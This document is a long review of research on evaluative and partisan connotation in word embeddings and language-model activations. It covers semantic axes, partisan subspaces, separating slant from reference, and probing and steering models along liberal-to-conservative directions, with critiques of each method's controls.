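Because of the spillover, changing a connotation that sounds purely descriptive can also change how much approval it carries. A researcher who steers a model's representation of a policy from "hard" towards "soft" may also make the policy seem kinder or more beautiful. Likewise, a phrase may score as "soft" in a model partly because people who use the phrase like what it refers to.

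Kozlowski and colleagues tried to remove the overlap with whitening, which stretches and squeezes the space until its main directions no longer vary together. Whitening is known to reduce spillover, but here it also lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. That is good evidence that the overlap is part of how people judge words and not just a result of the model packing too much into too little space.

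Still, some axes overlap more than others. In Gemma 3 12B, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, so a push along one would barely move the other. Spillover also doesn't always work both ways. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), steering the emotional intensity of a model's text hardly changed how positive it was, but steering the text to be either more positive or more negative made it more intense. A nonzero cosine between the two axes can't explain this, because it would make one of those two pushes lower the intensity. The likelier explanation is that very pleasant and very unpleasant language are both exciting.

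The relationship also depends on what the word describes. Darnell, in *A Technique for Determining the Evaluative Discrimination Capacity and Polarity*, a thesis on Osgood's method, concluded that a scale that separates good from bad for one concept may not do so for an unrelated one. For example, "soft" is praise when it describes a pillow but criticism when it describes a prosecutor. The cosine between "soft–hard" and "good–bad" is the same in both cases, so it may predict the wrong direction in the political cases where the connotation matters.

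### Whose evaluation?

Most people agree about whether "peace" is better than "fraud", so it makes sense to average their ratings. "Socialism" is different. In Gallup's *Image of Capitalism Slips to 54% in U.S.*, a survey from August 2025, 39% of Americans viewed socialism positively, but this was 66% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans. The average had changed little since 2010 because Democrats had become more favourable while Republicans had become less so. (It has since risen a little, passing 40% for the first time in September 2026, as Saad (2026) reports in *Socialism's Positive Rating Tops 40% for First Time*.)

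If half of the raters give a contested word +2 and the other half give it −2, it averages 0, and so does "chair" if everyone gives it 0. The two words could likewise land at the same point on an axis from bad to good, although "chair" is neutral and the other word is bitterly disputed.

Democrats and Republicans could share an axis from bad to good but place "socialism" at opposite ends of it. Osgood and his colleagues found roughly this during the 1952 presidential election, when they had 103 voters in a Midwestern town rate 20 politicians and issues. The main dimensions along which the ratings varied were almost identical in every group of voters, but supporters of the Democrat, Adlai Stevenson, rated "socialism" as significantly fairer than did Republicans who preferred the conservative Robert Taft.

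The main political dimension, however, ran from fair, strong and active to unfair, weak and passive. All three contributed about equally, and the dimension's cosine with the "fair–unfair" scale was only 0.55 to 0.58, so it was not purely evaluative. Voters seem to have judged politicians and policies on approval and strength together. An axis built from "good" and "bad" might therefore miss part of what it means to favour something in politics.

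The Kozlowski studies don't establish whose opinion determines where "socialism" lies on a model's axis. The position could reflect an average over the training text, which gives more weight to people who write a lot about socialism than to people who only answer polls. It could also reflect alignment training. The high correlations with the survey don't settle the question, because a few contested words among the 360 could be badly misplaced without much effect on the overall correlation. The 2025 study dropped the survey's "liberal–conservative" scale because the ratings varied too much for a reliable estimate.

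A next step would be to correlate the projections with Democrats' and Republicans' ratings separately. Each word has only about 24 ratings per scale, so each party would supply a dozen at best. The comparison would therefore need a larger survey or many political words. The 2025 study also used only single-token words, which excludes "death tax", but the 2026 study's prompts would work just as well with phrases.

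"Socialism" is not an ideal word to start with, because people disagree about what it refers to as well as whether it is good. When CBS News asked Americans in August 2026 what the word means, Republicans more often mentioned government control, and Democrats tended to mention equality, fairness and public services. Some of the gap in approval may come from people judging different things. A pair such as "estate tax" and "death tax", which name the same tax, would make a cleaner test.

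## Partisan slant in word vectors, and whether it can be separated from reference

An evaluative axis can show that "death tax" is closer to condemnation than "estate tax" is, but not which party says "death tax". To find that out, researchers need a partisan axis, a direction that separates one political camp's language from another's.

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022), in *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, distinguish two levels of association behind partisan slant, semantic and indexical. American conservatives often frame immigrants as criminals, while liberals often frame them as victims, where a frame is a choice of which side of an issue to stress. The semantic association forms because people who use the criminal frame write "immigrants" near words about crime, which brings the vectors of those words closer together. The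 indexical association forms because conservatives use this frame more than liberals do, so the frame comes to mark its user as a conservative. Partisan slant in a vector is then any systematic link between the vector's position and the political camp of the text it came from. In the extreme case, one could tell the camp from the vector alone.

A frame doesn't always mark a camp. Both parties talk about "fighting" cancer, for example.

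### Axes from political words

The simplest way to get a partisan axis is to use the same method as for the evaluative one, with party words in place of "good" and "bad". Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews (2020) tried this in *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings*, using tweets from 576 accounts of presidential candidates and members of Congress. English has obvious word pairs for gender, such as "she" and "he", but not for party, so they looked at the words each party's politicians tweeted most and came up with 28 pairs, 20 of which they could use. These included "illegal" and "refugee", "hoax" and "investigation", "capitalism" and "socialism", and "Fox" and "CNN". The partisan axis was the main direction along which the pairs differed.

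The list mixes several kinds of difference. "Fox" and "CNN" name rival broadcasters, "hoax" and "investigation" express opposite judgments of what may be the same inquiry, and "illegal" and "refugee" can refer to different people. One pair is probably reversed. Gordon and colleagues put "trumpcare" on the Republican side and "obamacare" on the Democratic side. But in *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found #trumpcare among the five most strongly liberal terms in politicians' tweets, presumably because Democrats used the name to attack Republican health plans.

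Gordon and colleagues then trained a separate embedding for each group of politicians and scored how closely its words aligned with the partisan axis. The Republican presidential candidates scored 0.97, by far the highest, which the researchers attribute to Donald Trump's tweets. This number seems implausible, since a score of 1 would mean that every word lay exactly along the axis. The group had only 3,821 tweets, compared with 363,772 from House Republicans, so its vectors were probably too poorly trained to support any conclusion about Trump.

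Their comparison of neighbours is easier to believe. The words closest to "immigrant" included "aliens", "arrested" and "murder" in the Republican embedding, and "refugees", "undocumented" and "indefinitely" in the Democratic one. Gordon and colleagues also doubt that one axis is enough, because people can differ over authority and liberty as well as left and right. Their pairs are specific to American politics in 2019, so another country or decade would need different ones.

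Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, used words for the two political camps to build a conservative-to-liberal axis in each of seven existing embeddings. The embeddings were trained on news, Wikipedia, Twitter or general web pages. He then projected 3,623 words that a standard lexicon labels positive or negative onto each axis. In all seven embeddings, negative words tended to lie towards the conservative end. Sixteen other lexicons showed the same association, at mild to moderate strength. When he compared the axis with pairs of antonyms, the conservative end matched words such as "intolerant" and "stingy", and the liberal end matched "tolerant" and "generous".

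This measures how people write about conservatives, not how conservatives write. A left-leaning majority among the writers could explain it. Some of it may also come from the everyday meaning of "liberal", which is close to "generous" and "broad-minded", since a fixed embedding blends a word's senses. The plural "liberals" rarely has that meaning, so this can't be the whole explanation. Rozado also points out that lexicons label both words for victims, such as "sufferer", and words for bad character, such as "uncompassionate", as negative. The antonyms suggest that the conservative association is mostly with bad character.

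### Comparing the camps' own embeddings

Training a separate embedding on each camp's text can show whether the two camps would disagree about "conservative", which an embedding of pooled text can't. Rozado and al-Gharbi (2022), in *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms*, did this for 47 American news outlets, using 27 million articles from 1975 to 2019. Left-leaning outlets associated positive words with the names of people and groups on the left and negative words with those on the right, and right-leaning outlets did the reverse. The strength of the pattern correlated at more than 0.7 with people's ratings of the outlets' bias.

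A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings, which is good for a method that doesn't use them. But the phrase counts in Rozado's 2025 study reached 0.80 on a similar number of outlets, so embeddings are not obviously better than counting for just ranking newspapers. Centrist outlets showed milder associations that mostly pointed the same way as those of left-leaning outlets, which may partly explain why the seven ready-made embeddings lean as they do.

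Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, had less success with a related task. They collected 500,000 articles, also from 47 American outlets, trained embeddings on the left, centre and right subsets, and ran the WEAT for gender, ethnicity and religion. The word2vec results did not fit well with psychologists' findings about the prejudices of liberals and conservatives. Embeddings better suited to rare words and small corpora came closer but still didn't match. The mismatch could be a failure of measurement, as the researchers suppose, but the prejudices in an outlet's articles may also differ from those its readers report in questionnaires.

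To compare a word across two embeddings, researchers first rotate one embedding until the vectors for the words common to both match as closely as possible. This is necessary because training starts from random vectors, so a word can get different vectors even if both camps use it identically. The rotation doesn't change any distances within the embedding. Researchers then measure the distance between the word's two vectors, usually as one minus their cosine.

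Some distance remains even for words that both camps use in the same way. *Frankly Speaking* (2026), a study of congressional newsletters, calls this the noise floor and sets a similar baseline for lists of neighbours. The researchers take the ten words used most like a target word in each party's newsletters and compute the overlap:

J = (words on both lists) / (words on either list)

If the lists share four words, together they contain 16 different words, so J = 4/16 = 0.25. The researchers then split one party's newsletters at random, train an embedding on each half and compute J again. If two halves of the Republican newsletters also score 0.25, a score of 0.25 between Republicans and Democrats is no evidence of a partisan difference. Gordon's study has no such baseline for its "immigrant" lists, although they look striking.

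Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectograms*, compared two Reddit forums, r/Republican and r/Democrats, with more than half a million comments each. The distance between a word's vectors in the two forums correlated at −0.51 with its frequency, so ranking words by distance favours rare ones. It also favours words with several senses, such as "settlement". *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media* (2023), which checked distances between left and right embeddings against human judgments, notes that cosines reflect differences in topic and context as well as in meaning.

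Enggaard and colleagues therefore looked at what each difference consists of. They subtracted a word's vector in one embedding from its vector in the other and projected the rest of the vocabulary onto the result:

difference = (vector in r/Republican) − (vector in r/Democrats)

For "republican", this direction ran from "filth" and "treasonous" at the r/Democrats end to "hopeful" and "constructive" at the r/Republican end. Politicians' names showed the same contrast between praise and abuse. For "juvenile", the characteristic associations were "violent", "arrest" and "incarcerate" in r/Republican, and "reform", "justice" and "system" in r/Democrats. Neither forum was clearly more favorable to juveniles, but they disagreed about what the problem was. "Keystone", the name of a disputed oil pipeline, was associated with "gas" and "production" in one forum and with "unemployment" and "gdp" in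 the other. So the partisan difference is largely one of approval for some words and of emphasis for others.

### A partisan subspace without word lists

All these methods require someone to say in advance which words or texts belong to which camp. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this by using the network of political forums on Reddit. Forums that share many users probably have similar politics, so a vector that reflects a forum's politics should help predict which other forums share its users.

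They used the base version of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters and 768 numbers in each activation. For every year from 2013 to 2019, they chose 1,000 political terms, such as "abortion" and "social security". For each forum, they ran the comments through BERT and averaged the activations for each term. The model was the same for every forum, so any difference between a term's averages came from the surrounding text.

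Next, they trained a small network to predict the links between forums from these averages. It begins by rotating the 768-dimensional space, which loses no information but can gather what is relevant into a few dimensions. During training, the network pays a penalty for each dimension it uses:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × (departure from a pure rotation) + λ₂ × (weight on the dimensions)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two penalties. A dimension drops out if it doesn't improve the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. The remaining dimensions form what Hofmann and colleagues call the ideological subspace.

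Between 6 and 19 of the 768 dimensions remained, depending on the year. The researchers measured how often the network ranked a linked pair of forums above an unlinked one, using terms and links held out of training. The average was 69.2% with the subspace and 69.8% with all 768 dimensions, where guessing would give 50%. The reduction therefore barely lowered accuracy, though even the full activations predicted the links only moderately well. Because at least six dimensions remained each year, the result also supports the doubt about a single axis. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) likewise describes the partisan representation in a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as multi-dimensional.

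The subspace separated left from right, although nobody had labelled the forums. In 2013, a simple classifier could tell a socialist forum from a conservative one with 95% accuracy using the subspace and 89% using the full activations. By 2019, accuracy had fallen to 62% in the subspace but was still 84% in the full activations. Over the same period, forums for and against Donald Trump began to separate in the subspace. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that attitudes to Trump had replaced left and right as the main division on political Reddit. BERT's activations still contained the left–right difference, but it was no longer the best predictor of who talked to whom. A partisan axis from one year may therefore describe political divisions poorly in later years.

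### Does the partisan subspace contain good and bad?

To interpret the subspace, Hofmann and colleagues projected 972 pairs of antonyms into it. They scored each pair by adding the lengths of the two projected vectors:

score = |p*| + |q*|

where p* and q* are the two words' vectors within the subspace. High-scoring pairs included "moral" and "immoral", "biased" and "impartial", "useful" and "useless", and "patriot" and "traitor". Low-scoring ones included "north" and "south", "husband" and "wife", and "lock" and "unlock". The researchers conclude that the subspace carries abstract evaluative meaning.

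Judging by its highest- and lowest-scoring words, the subspace has more to do with moral and political judgment than with simple liking, so it is not the same as the evaluative axis. Some strongly evaluative words scored low. In both 2013 and 2017, "happy" and "unhappy" were among the lowest-scoring adjectives, and "hate" and "love" were among the lowest-scoring verbs. "Dislike" and "liking" were near the bottom of the nouns in 2013. Some of the top pairs, such as "executive" and "legislative" or "client" and "server", were not evaluative at all.

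Human ratings seem to support this reading. The 100 highest-scoring pairs had more abstract words than the 100 lowest, and their words were slightly more related to morality (0.122 against 0.104 on a scale from 0 to 1). Ratings of emotional tone showed no clear trend, but this is little evidence about pleasantness, because the researchers averaged the ratings of the two words in each pair. "Happy" and "unhappy" would therefore look like a pair of neutral words. The morality ratings don't have this problem, because "moral" and "immoral" both concern morality.

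The score itself is also an odd choice. It measures how large the two words' components in the subspace are, not how far apart the words are there. If "moral" and "immoral" both land at (3, 0), they score 6, although the subspace doesn't distinguish them. A pair like "happy" at (1, 0) and "unhappy" at (−1, 0) scores only 2, although the subspace puts them on opposite sides. Hofmann and colleagues report that other formulas gave similar results, which lessens the concern. A more direct test would compute the share of an evaluative axis's squared length that lies inside the subspace. A random axis would have about 1% to 2.5% there (6/768 to 19/768), so a share of, say, 30% would show a real overlap.

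The Reddit studies are compatible because party names and politicians attract plain praise and abuse, while policy terms differ more in which considerations people bring to them. Xiao and colleagues similarly warn against equating political polarity with sentiment. Most of the names and noun phrases in the tweets they studied are neutral in tone but can still lean towards a party, so an evaluative axis would miss much of that lean.

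### Training one vector for reference and another for slant

If slant is separate from reference, it should be possible to remove the slant and keep the reference. Webson and colleagues built their network to do this. It turns each word2vec vector into two 300-dimensional vectors. The denotation vector should keep what the word refers to and lose its slant, and the connotation vector should do the opposite.

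The network needs labels for both connotation and denotation. Connotation labels were easy to get, since speeches from 1981 to 2011 could be labelled by party, and news articles from the left, centre and right by outlet. Denotation labels were harder to find. One variant used the bill under debate (1,029 possible bills), and another used the policy topic (41 topics). Two other variants had no denotation labels and instead used word2vec's own task, predicting a word's neighbours.

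Training works as a contest. Take the denotation vectors in the variant with policy topics. One probe tries to predict the topic of a sentence from the average of its words' vectors, and the network adjusts the vectors to help it. Another probe tries to predict the speaker's party, and the network adjusts the vectors to make that prediction as close as possible to 50–50. A prediction of "90% Republican" costs the network about 0.37, and an even split costs it nothing. The party probe meanwhile keeps learning, so it goes on finding whatever traces of party remain. The loss for the denotation vectors is

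L_D = σ(error of the topic probe) + σ(distance of the party prediction from an even split)

where σ is the same squashing function that word2vec uses to turn a dot product into a probability. The connotation vectors have a mirror-image loss, L_C, which favours a good prediction of party and an uninformative one of topic. The total is

L = L_D + L_C + [1 − cos(rebuilt vector, original vector)]

The last term comes from a component that is trained to rebuild the original word2vec vector from the two new ones. Without it, the new vectors kept only the information that helped the probes and lost the rest of the word's meaning.

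If the method works, "estate tax" and "death tax" should become more similar in their denotation vectors and less similar in their connotation vectors. The same should hold for "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens". The table gives the cosine similarity for each pair before and after the split.

| Pair | Text and reference labels | Original | Denotation vectors | Connotation vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
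| Estate tax, death tax | Speeches on bills, labelled by bill | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| | Speeches on bills, labelled by topic | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| | Larger set of speeches, no labels | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| | Partisan news, no labels | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Undocumented workers, illegal aliens | Speeches on bills, labelled by bill | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| | Speeches on bills, labelled by topic | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
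| | Larger set of speeches, no labels | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.33 |
| | Partisan news, no labels | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

In the speeches, the method works almost perfectly on the tax phrases. With topic labels, their denotation vectors become nearly identical and their connotation vectors nearly unrelated. In the news articles, their connotation vectors hardly separate.

The separation works less well for the immigration phrases. With bill labels, almost nothing changes. With topic labels, both changes go the wrong way, and the phrases become less similar in reference and more similar in slant. This may be due to a shortage of data, since the researchers' topic counts list about 28,000 sentences on taxation and only about 2,200 on immigration. The phrases are also not exact synonyms, but that doesn't explain why their connotation vectors became more alike.

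Webson and colleagues tested 13 such pairs in the larger set of speeches. All 13 moved apart in their connotation vectors, but only five moved closer together in their denotation vectors, as intended, and that count includes the tax pair, which didn't move at all to two decimal places. They also checked words that one party used more than 70% of the time. In the same variant, 71% of these words' nearest neighbours leaned towards the same party, both before the split and in the denotation vectors. The network had added party information to the connotation vectors without removing it from the denotation vectors. With topic labels, the same figure fell from 76% to 59%, and in the news articles it fell from 66% to 40%, so removal partly worked there.

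The pairs are also an imperfect test. "Waterboarding" is one method of interrogation, not another name for it. "Tax expenditures" are tax breaks, which most people would distinguish from "spending programs". If the denotation vectors of these phrases move apart, as they did in the larger set of speeches, that might be the correct result.

### What remains and what gets lost

Whether a probe finds slant in a vector depends on how powerful the probe is. Webson and colleagues first trained their network against single-layer probes, which by the end of training could no longer find what the network was supposed to remove. But a four-layer probe did as well on the same vectors as if they had never been split, so the researchers used four-layer probes from then on. A still more powerful probe might find slant in the resulting vectors too. A probe's failure therefore shows only that the information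 is hard for that kind of probe to read.

Xiao and colleagues had a similar problem with a different design. They gave each word in their politicians' tweets one number for political polarity and a separate vector for neutral meaning, and trained the vector so that a classifier could not read party from it. Yet a new classifier could still identify a politician's party from the neutral vectors with 81% accuracy, compared with 84% for word2vec-style vectors trained without any attempt at separation. For ordinary users outside the training data, the neutral vectors gave 66% and the word2vec-style ones 65%. The polarity number identified politicians' party with 99% accuracy, so the method captured slant in that number without removing it from the neutral vectors.

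Removing slant can also destroy useful information. Webson and colleagues tested this with a search system that ranked news articles for 410 political queries. With the original vectors, 57% of the top results for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets, and with the denotation vectors the results were almost evenly balanced. But the share of the top ten results that were relevant fell from 78% to 37%. The researchers judged relevance for only ten queries, or 100 results, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

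The drop in precision also casts doubt on the gain in balance, because a system that returned articles at random would also produce a politically mixed list. The connotation vectors were supposed to lose information about the subject, yet they had a precision of 0.64, well above that of the denotation vectors. Webson and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of real labels for reference in the news articles.

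Such losses should be expected more generally, because party and subject are correlated. Suppose Democrats speak 70% of the sentences about gun violence. A probe that detects the subject can predict "Democrat" and be right 70% of the time, however neutral the wording. To lower the probe's accuracy to 50%, the network has to remove some information about the subject. So as long as the parties differ in how often they discuss each subject, no method can remove every trace of party and keep the subject intact. One remedy would be to balance the training text so that each party contributes equally on each subject. Party would then be predictable only from how people speak about the subject, which is what the connotation vector is meant to represent.

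### Party use and connotation

The same difficulty affects the label. Webson and colleagues treat a word as partisan if one party says it much more often than the other. Their test set of highly partisan words from Congress includes phrases similar to "death tax", such as "tax code", but also "bridges", "mining", "Somalia" and "Joliet", a city in Illinois. Presumably the representatives of some places and the members of some committees had more reason to say these words. A listener who heard "Joliet" wouldn't infer that the speaker belonged to a particular party or approved of anything.

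Hashtags give even clearer examples. Three of the five most strongly conservative terms Xiao and colleagues found were #va10, #ia03 and #wa04, the names of electoral districts. Some of the #va10 tweets were about a forum the local Republican party hosted. The hashtag predicts party in that data, but it would be odd to say that Virginia's tenth district has a conservative connotation.

A party's use of a phrase is therefore evidence of the phrase's connotation, but the two are not the same. Frequency counts can also miss a connotation. If Democrats began constantly quoting "death tax" to mock it, the counts would even out, but the phrase would still sound Republican.

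Partisan connotation depends on what people who know the language would infer from the choice of words. One could test this by showing readers the same sentence with either "estate tax" or "death tax" and asking them to guess the speaker's party. A phrase has partisan connotation to the extent that the swap changes their guesses. "Bridges" has no rival name for the same thing, so a partisan difference in how often it is used reflects the topics each party discusses. Among existing measures, matched pairs come closest to this test, but Webson's 13 pairs are too few and too loosely matched to establish how well connotation can be separated from reference in general.

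Language models can pick up clues that people would overlook, so a model could represent a word as partisan even if most readers would not hear it that way. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), words tied to ideological conflict gave models the most confidence in guessing a writer's politics, while words such as "penny" and "car" gave them little. But some words from general topics also carried a partisan signal, and differences in word frequency alone did not explain the models' guesses.

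### Better controls since 2022

Later work on word vectors has mostly compared how political camps use the same words instead of trying to separate partisan slant from reference. *When Words Divide* (2026), for example, compares left-wing and right-wing Reddit communities from 2008 to 2023 and finds that they systematically use the same concepts in different contexts. The main advance is better controls, such as the split-half baseline in *Frankly Speaking*. That baseline would have been just as easy to compute in 2020 and would have shown which of the early contrasts were larger than chance.

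Tests of search systems have improved in the same way. Webson and colleagues started their queries from shared issues, but the queries soon moved to different subjects. Those for immigration included both "illegals caught voting 2016" and "opioid crisis afghanistan", for which different articles would be relevant whatever the searcher's politics. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) instead pairs a left-leaning and a right-leaning query about the same subject and gives both the same frame, because otherwise the two sides tend to ask about different aspects of a story. Each group of articles covers one news event and includes outlets of different leanings. If a system returns different articles for the two paired queries, a difference in subject cannot explain it.

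## Ideology directions in language model activations

Hofmann and colleagues found their partisan subspace without labelling anyone's politics. Researchers who study newer language models mostly use labels. They prompt a model about people whose politics they already know, record the activations and train a probe to predict each person's label. If the probe also works for people outside its training set, its weights define a direction in the activations that tracks the label.

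### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher has a few hundred prompts, each about one politician, and a number y for each politician that runs from liberal to conservative. She runs each prompt through the model and records an activation x, such as the output of one attention head. A linear probe predicts y with a weighted sum of the numbers in x:

prediction = θ · x

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The prediction equals the projection of x onto θ, multiplied by the length of θ. So a linear probe is also an axis, but the researcher fits it to examples instead of building it from antonyms.

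Ridge regression, a common way to find the weights, picks the θ that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over all prompts of (y − θ · x)² + λ|θ|²

The first part is the squared prediction error. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, an activation might have only one number, which is 1 for a politician with y = 0.5 and −1 for a politician with y = −0.5. Without the penalty, the best weight is 0.5, which fits both politicians perfectly. With λ = 1, the best weight is 1/3. The penalty makes the probe fit the training examples less closely, but also makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in them. This matters when an activation has 128 numbers and the researcher has fewer than 300 politicians to learn from.

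Testing the probe on new politicians catches most of the remaining overfitting, but some probe will still do fairly well by luck because researchers try so many. They usually train one on each attention head and report the best, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. Researchers therefore shuffle the labels, so that each politician gets someone else's score, and repeat the whole procedure. The best correlation they get this way shows how high a correlation luck alone can produce.

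The shuffled-label control doesn't identify which feature the probe uses, though. Republicans in Congress are more often men than Democrats are, for instance, so a probe that detected gender from first names would also outperform the shuffled baseline.

### Predicting how members of Congress vote

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) used this method to look for a liberal-to-conservative direction. The study used one prompt for everyone who served in the Congress of 2019 to 2021 and one for the president, covering 552 politicians in total. Each prompt asks for a statement by the politician and begins the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that".

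Kim and colleagues labeled legislators with their DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists compute from roll-call votes. The method places each legislator in a two-dimensional space and adjusts the positions to fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. Legislators who usually vote together end up close to each other. The labels are scores on the first dimension, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

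They tested three chat models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Vicuna is a further-trained version of Llama 2, so the three are not fully independent. They trained the probes on half of the politicians, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the politicians matches the true order and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

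| Model | Best head | Best head, non-linear probe | Best head, shuffled labels | Average of the 32 best heads | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.152 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.140 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.156 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

The probes clearly detected a real signal, since shuffled labels gave only about 0.15. Small neural networks did no better overall than weighted sums, which suggests that a linear relationship captures most of the information a single head contains about the scores. Many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8, and Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters.

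The last column comes from a test of whether the probes had learned anything more general than a list of lawmakers' scores, which the models may have seen in training. Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 American news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels rate articles.

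This transfer is more impressive than the original result, because counting words predicts DW-NOMINATE scores about as well. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) describes a regression that predicts the scores from two-word phrases in congressional speeches. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.849, but when the same regression was applied to segments of television news, the correlation was only 0.225. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the regression used the wording of a segment, while the language models were given the name of an outlet and could use any information about its reputation from their training data.

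### Party or ideology?

Most of a rank correlation of 0.85 could come from party alone, so it does not show that the probe can tell a moderate Republican from a very conservative one.

If the true order of four politicians from left to right is Democrat 1, Democrat 2, Republican 1, Republican 2, a probe that detects only party will put both Democrats on the left and order the members of each party at random. The rank correlation is 1 if both pairs are in the right order, 0.8 if one is, and 0.6 if neither is, so the average is 0.8. For two large parties of equal size that don't overlap, which is close to the truth for recent Congresses, the average is 0.75. Because ties lower the correlation less than random ordering does, a probe that gave all Democrats one score and all Republicans another would reach 0.87, which is as high as the best single attention heads.

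Kim and colleagues don't report the correlation within each party, but one can estimate it. If a probe always separates the parties, then

overall correlation ≈ 0.75 + 0.25 × (correlation within parties)

An overall correlation of 0.854 therefore implies a correlation of about 0.4 within parties. If the probe sometimes placed a Democrat among the Republicans, the correlation within parties would have to be higher than 0.4 to produce the same overall correlation. So the probes seem to contain some information about ideology within a party, but much less than one might infer from the overall correlation. Kim and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could compute the exact correlation within parties.

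DW-NOMINATE makes party and ideology hard to separate. When parties are strongly polarised, votes follow the party split, so a single dimension fits them well even if legislators disagree about several separate issues. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of ratings on the social network X, cites earlier work on this problem.

The probes also depend heavily on names. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) replaced the political prompt with a request to spell the politician's name backwards. Probes trained on these activations reached 0.68 to 0.77 in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the political prompt. Party alone would give about 0.68 to 0.77. The activations apparently contain a known politician's party affiliation even when the task doesn't require it, and the political prompt adds some information beyond that.

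The training prompts contain none of the politicians' own writing, so the probes can't have learned from its style. A researcher could avoid the dependence on names by training a probe on politicians' own words, as *The Amplifying Mirror* does with tweets by members of Congress.

### Reading an essay word by word

The probes also gave sensible predictions on text that names nobody, which suggests that they track more than the party of a famous person. Kim and colleagues asked the models for essays on disputed issues and applied a probe to the activation at every token. In an essay on immigration by Mistral, the predicted slant was liberal where the text reported that immigrants bring benefits and conservative where it reported worries about jobs and social problems. In an essay on abortion, the predicted slant was liberal where the text discussed a woman's right to decide and conservative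 where it discussed the ending of a human life.

The probe seems to track the viewpoint that the current words express. It can't be measuring a fixed opinion of the model's, because both essays present the two sides in turn. A balanced essay can therefore produce activations that score as slanted on nearly every sentence, as one would expect of any model that can describe both sides accurately.

Each essay keeps to one issue, so its subject can't explain the swings. But in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, GPT-4o guessed the party of people on a debating site much better from their posts about religion than from those about sports or music. A probe's average over an essay could therefore reflect the choice of subject as well as how the essay treats it.

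Approval is a more serious confound. In the immigration essay, the liberal passages are favorable to immigration and the conservative ones are critical of it, so a probe that partly tracked the evaluative axis would give much the same readings. Essays about gun ownership or tax cuts would help separate ideology from approval, because the liberal side is usually critical of both. Kim and colleagues report similar results for many other essays, but they judged those results by eye and left a systematic test to later work.

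The scores also have no reliable zero point. Across 90 essays per model, the average score was slightly conservative: 0.05 for Llama 2 and Vicuna, and 0.14 for Mistral. But raters placed the same models' statements of opinion on the liberal side of the scale. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the prompts differed. The researchers set the scale with prompts about politicians, so 0 may not mean "neutral" in an essay, and a score of 0.14 doesn't show that Mistral has hidden conservative views.

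### Steering with the probe's direction

Kim and colleagues next tested whether the direction could change what the models wrote. While a model generated text, they replaced the activation x of each selected head with

x + α σ θ

where θ is the probe's list of weights, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and α sets the strength. Positive values of α should make the text more conservative and negative values more liberal. They tried seven strengths from −30 to 30, steered between 16 and 96 heads at once, and collected 1,134 statements on nine issues, such as gun control and climate change. Beyond 30 in either direction, most of the text was incoherent.

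GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement on a seven-point scale. Ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) also rated 21 of the statements, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (intraclass correlation 0.91). When Kim and colleagues steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering accounts for roughly 37% of the variation in slant in Llama 2 and about 15% in the other two models. Steering worked most reliably for immigration and abortion, and least reliably for free speech and trust in science.

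Some steered texts are inconsistent. One conservative statement on same-sex marriage begins by saying that everyone should be able to marry a person of their choice, then defines marriage as between a man and a woman. Steering can also change a text's emphasis without changing its position. Given a neutral summary of a 2024 law on nuclear energy, Llama 2 supported the law under both liberal and conservative steering. The liberal text stressed climate change and marginalised communities, while the conservative one stressed independence from Russia and China.

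A head can also predict ideology well without having much influence on the text. One of the ten most predictive heads in Llama 2 is in layer 26, but steering the heads in layers 22 to 32 had no effect on slant (a correlation of −0.022). Steering the earlier layers gave a correlation of 0.540.

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested the same kind of direction on other tasks, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One task was to classify each of 240 policy statements as leaning liberal or conservative. Llama 2 labelled most of the statements conservative when steered to the left and most of them liberal when steered to the right, as though steering had moved the midpoint it used to classify them. Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite, labelling more statements liberal when steered to the left, although this reversed when Zhang steered 32 heads instead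 of 8, 16, 64 or 96. Steering had limited effects when the models simulated a voter choosing between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

So the direction affects more than the tone of political statements, but it may not have the same effect in every model or task.

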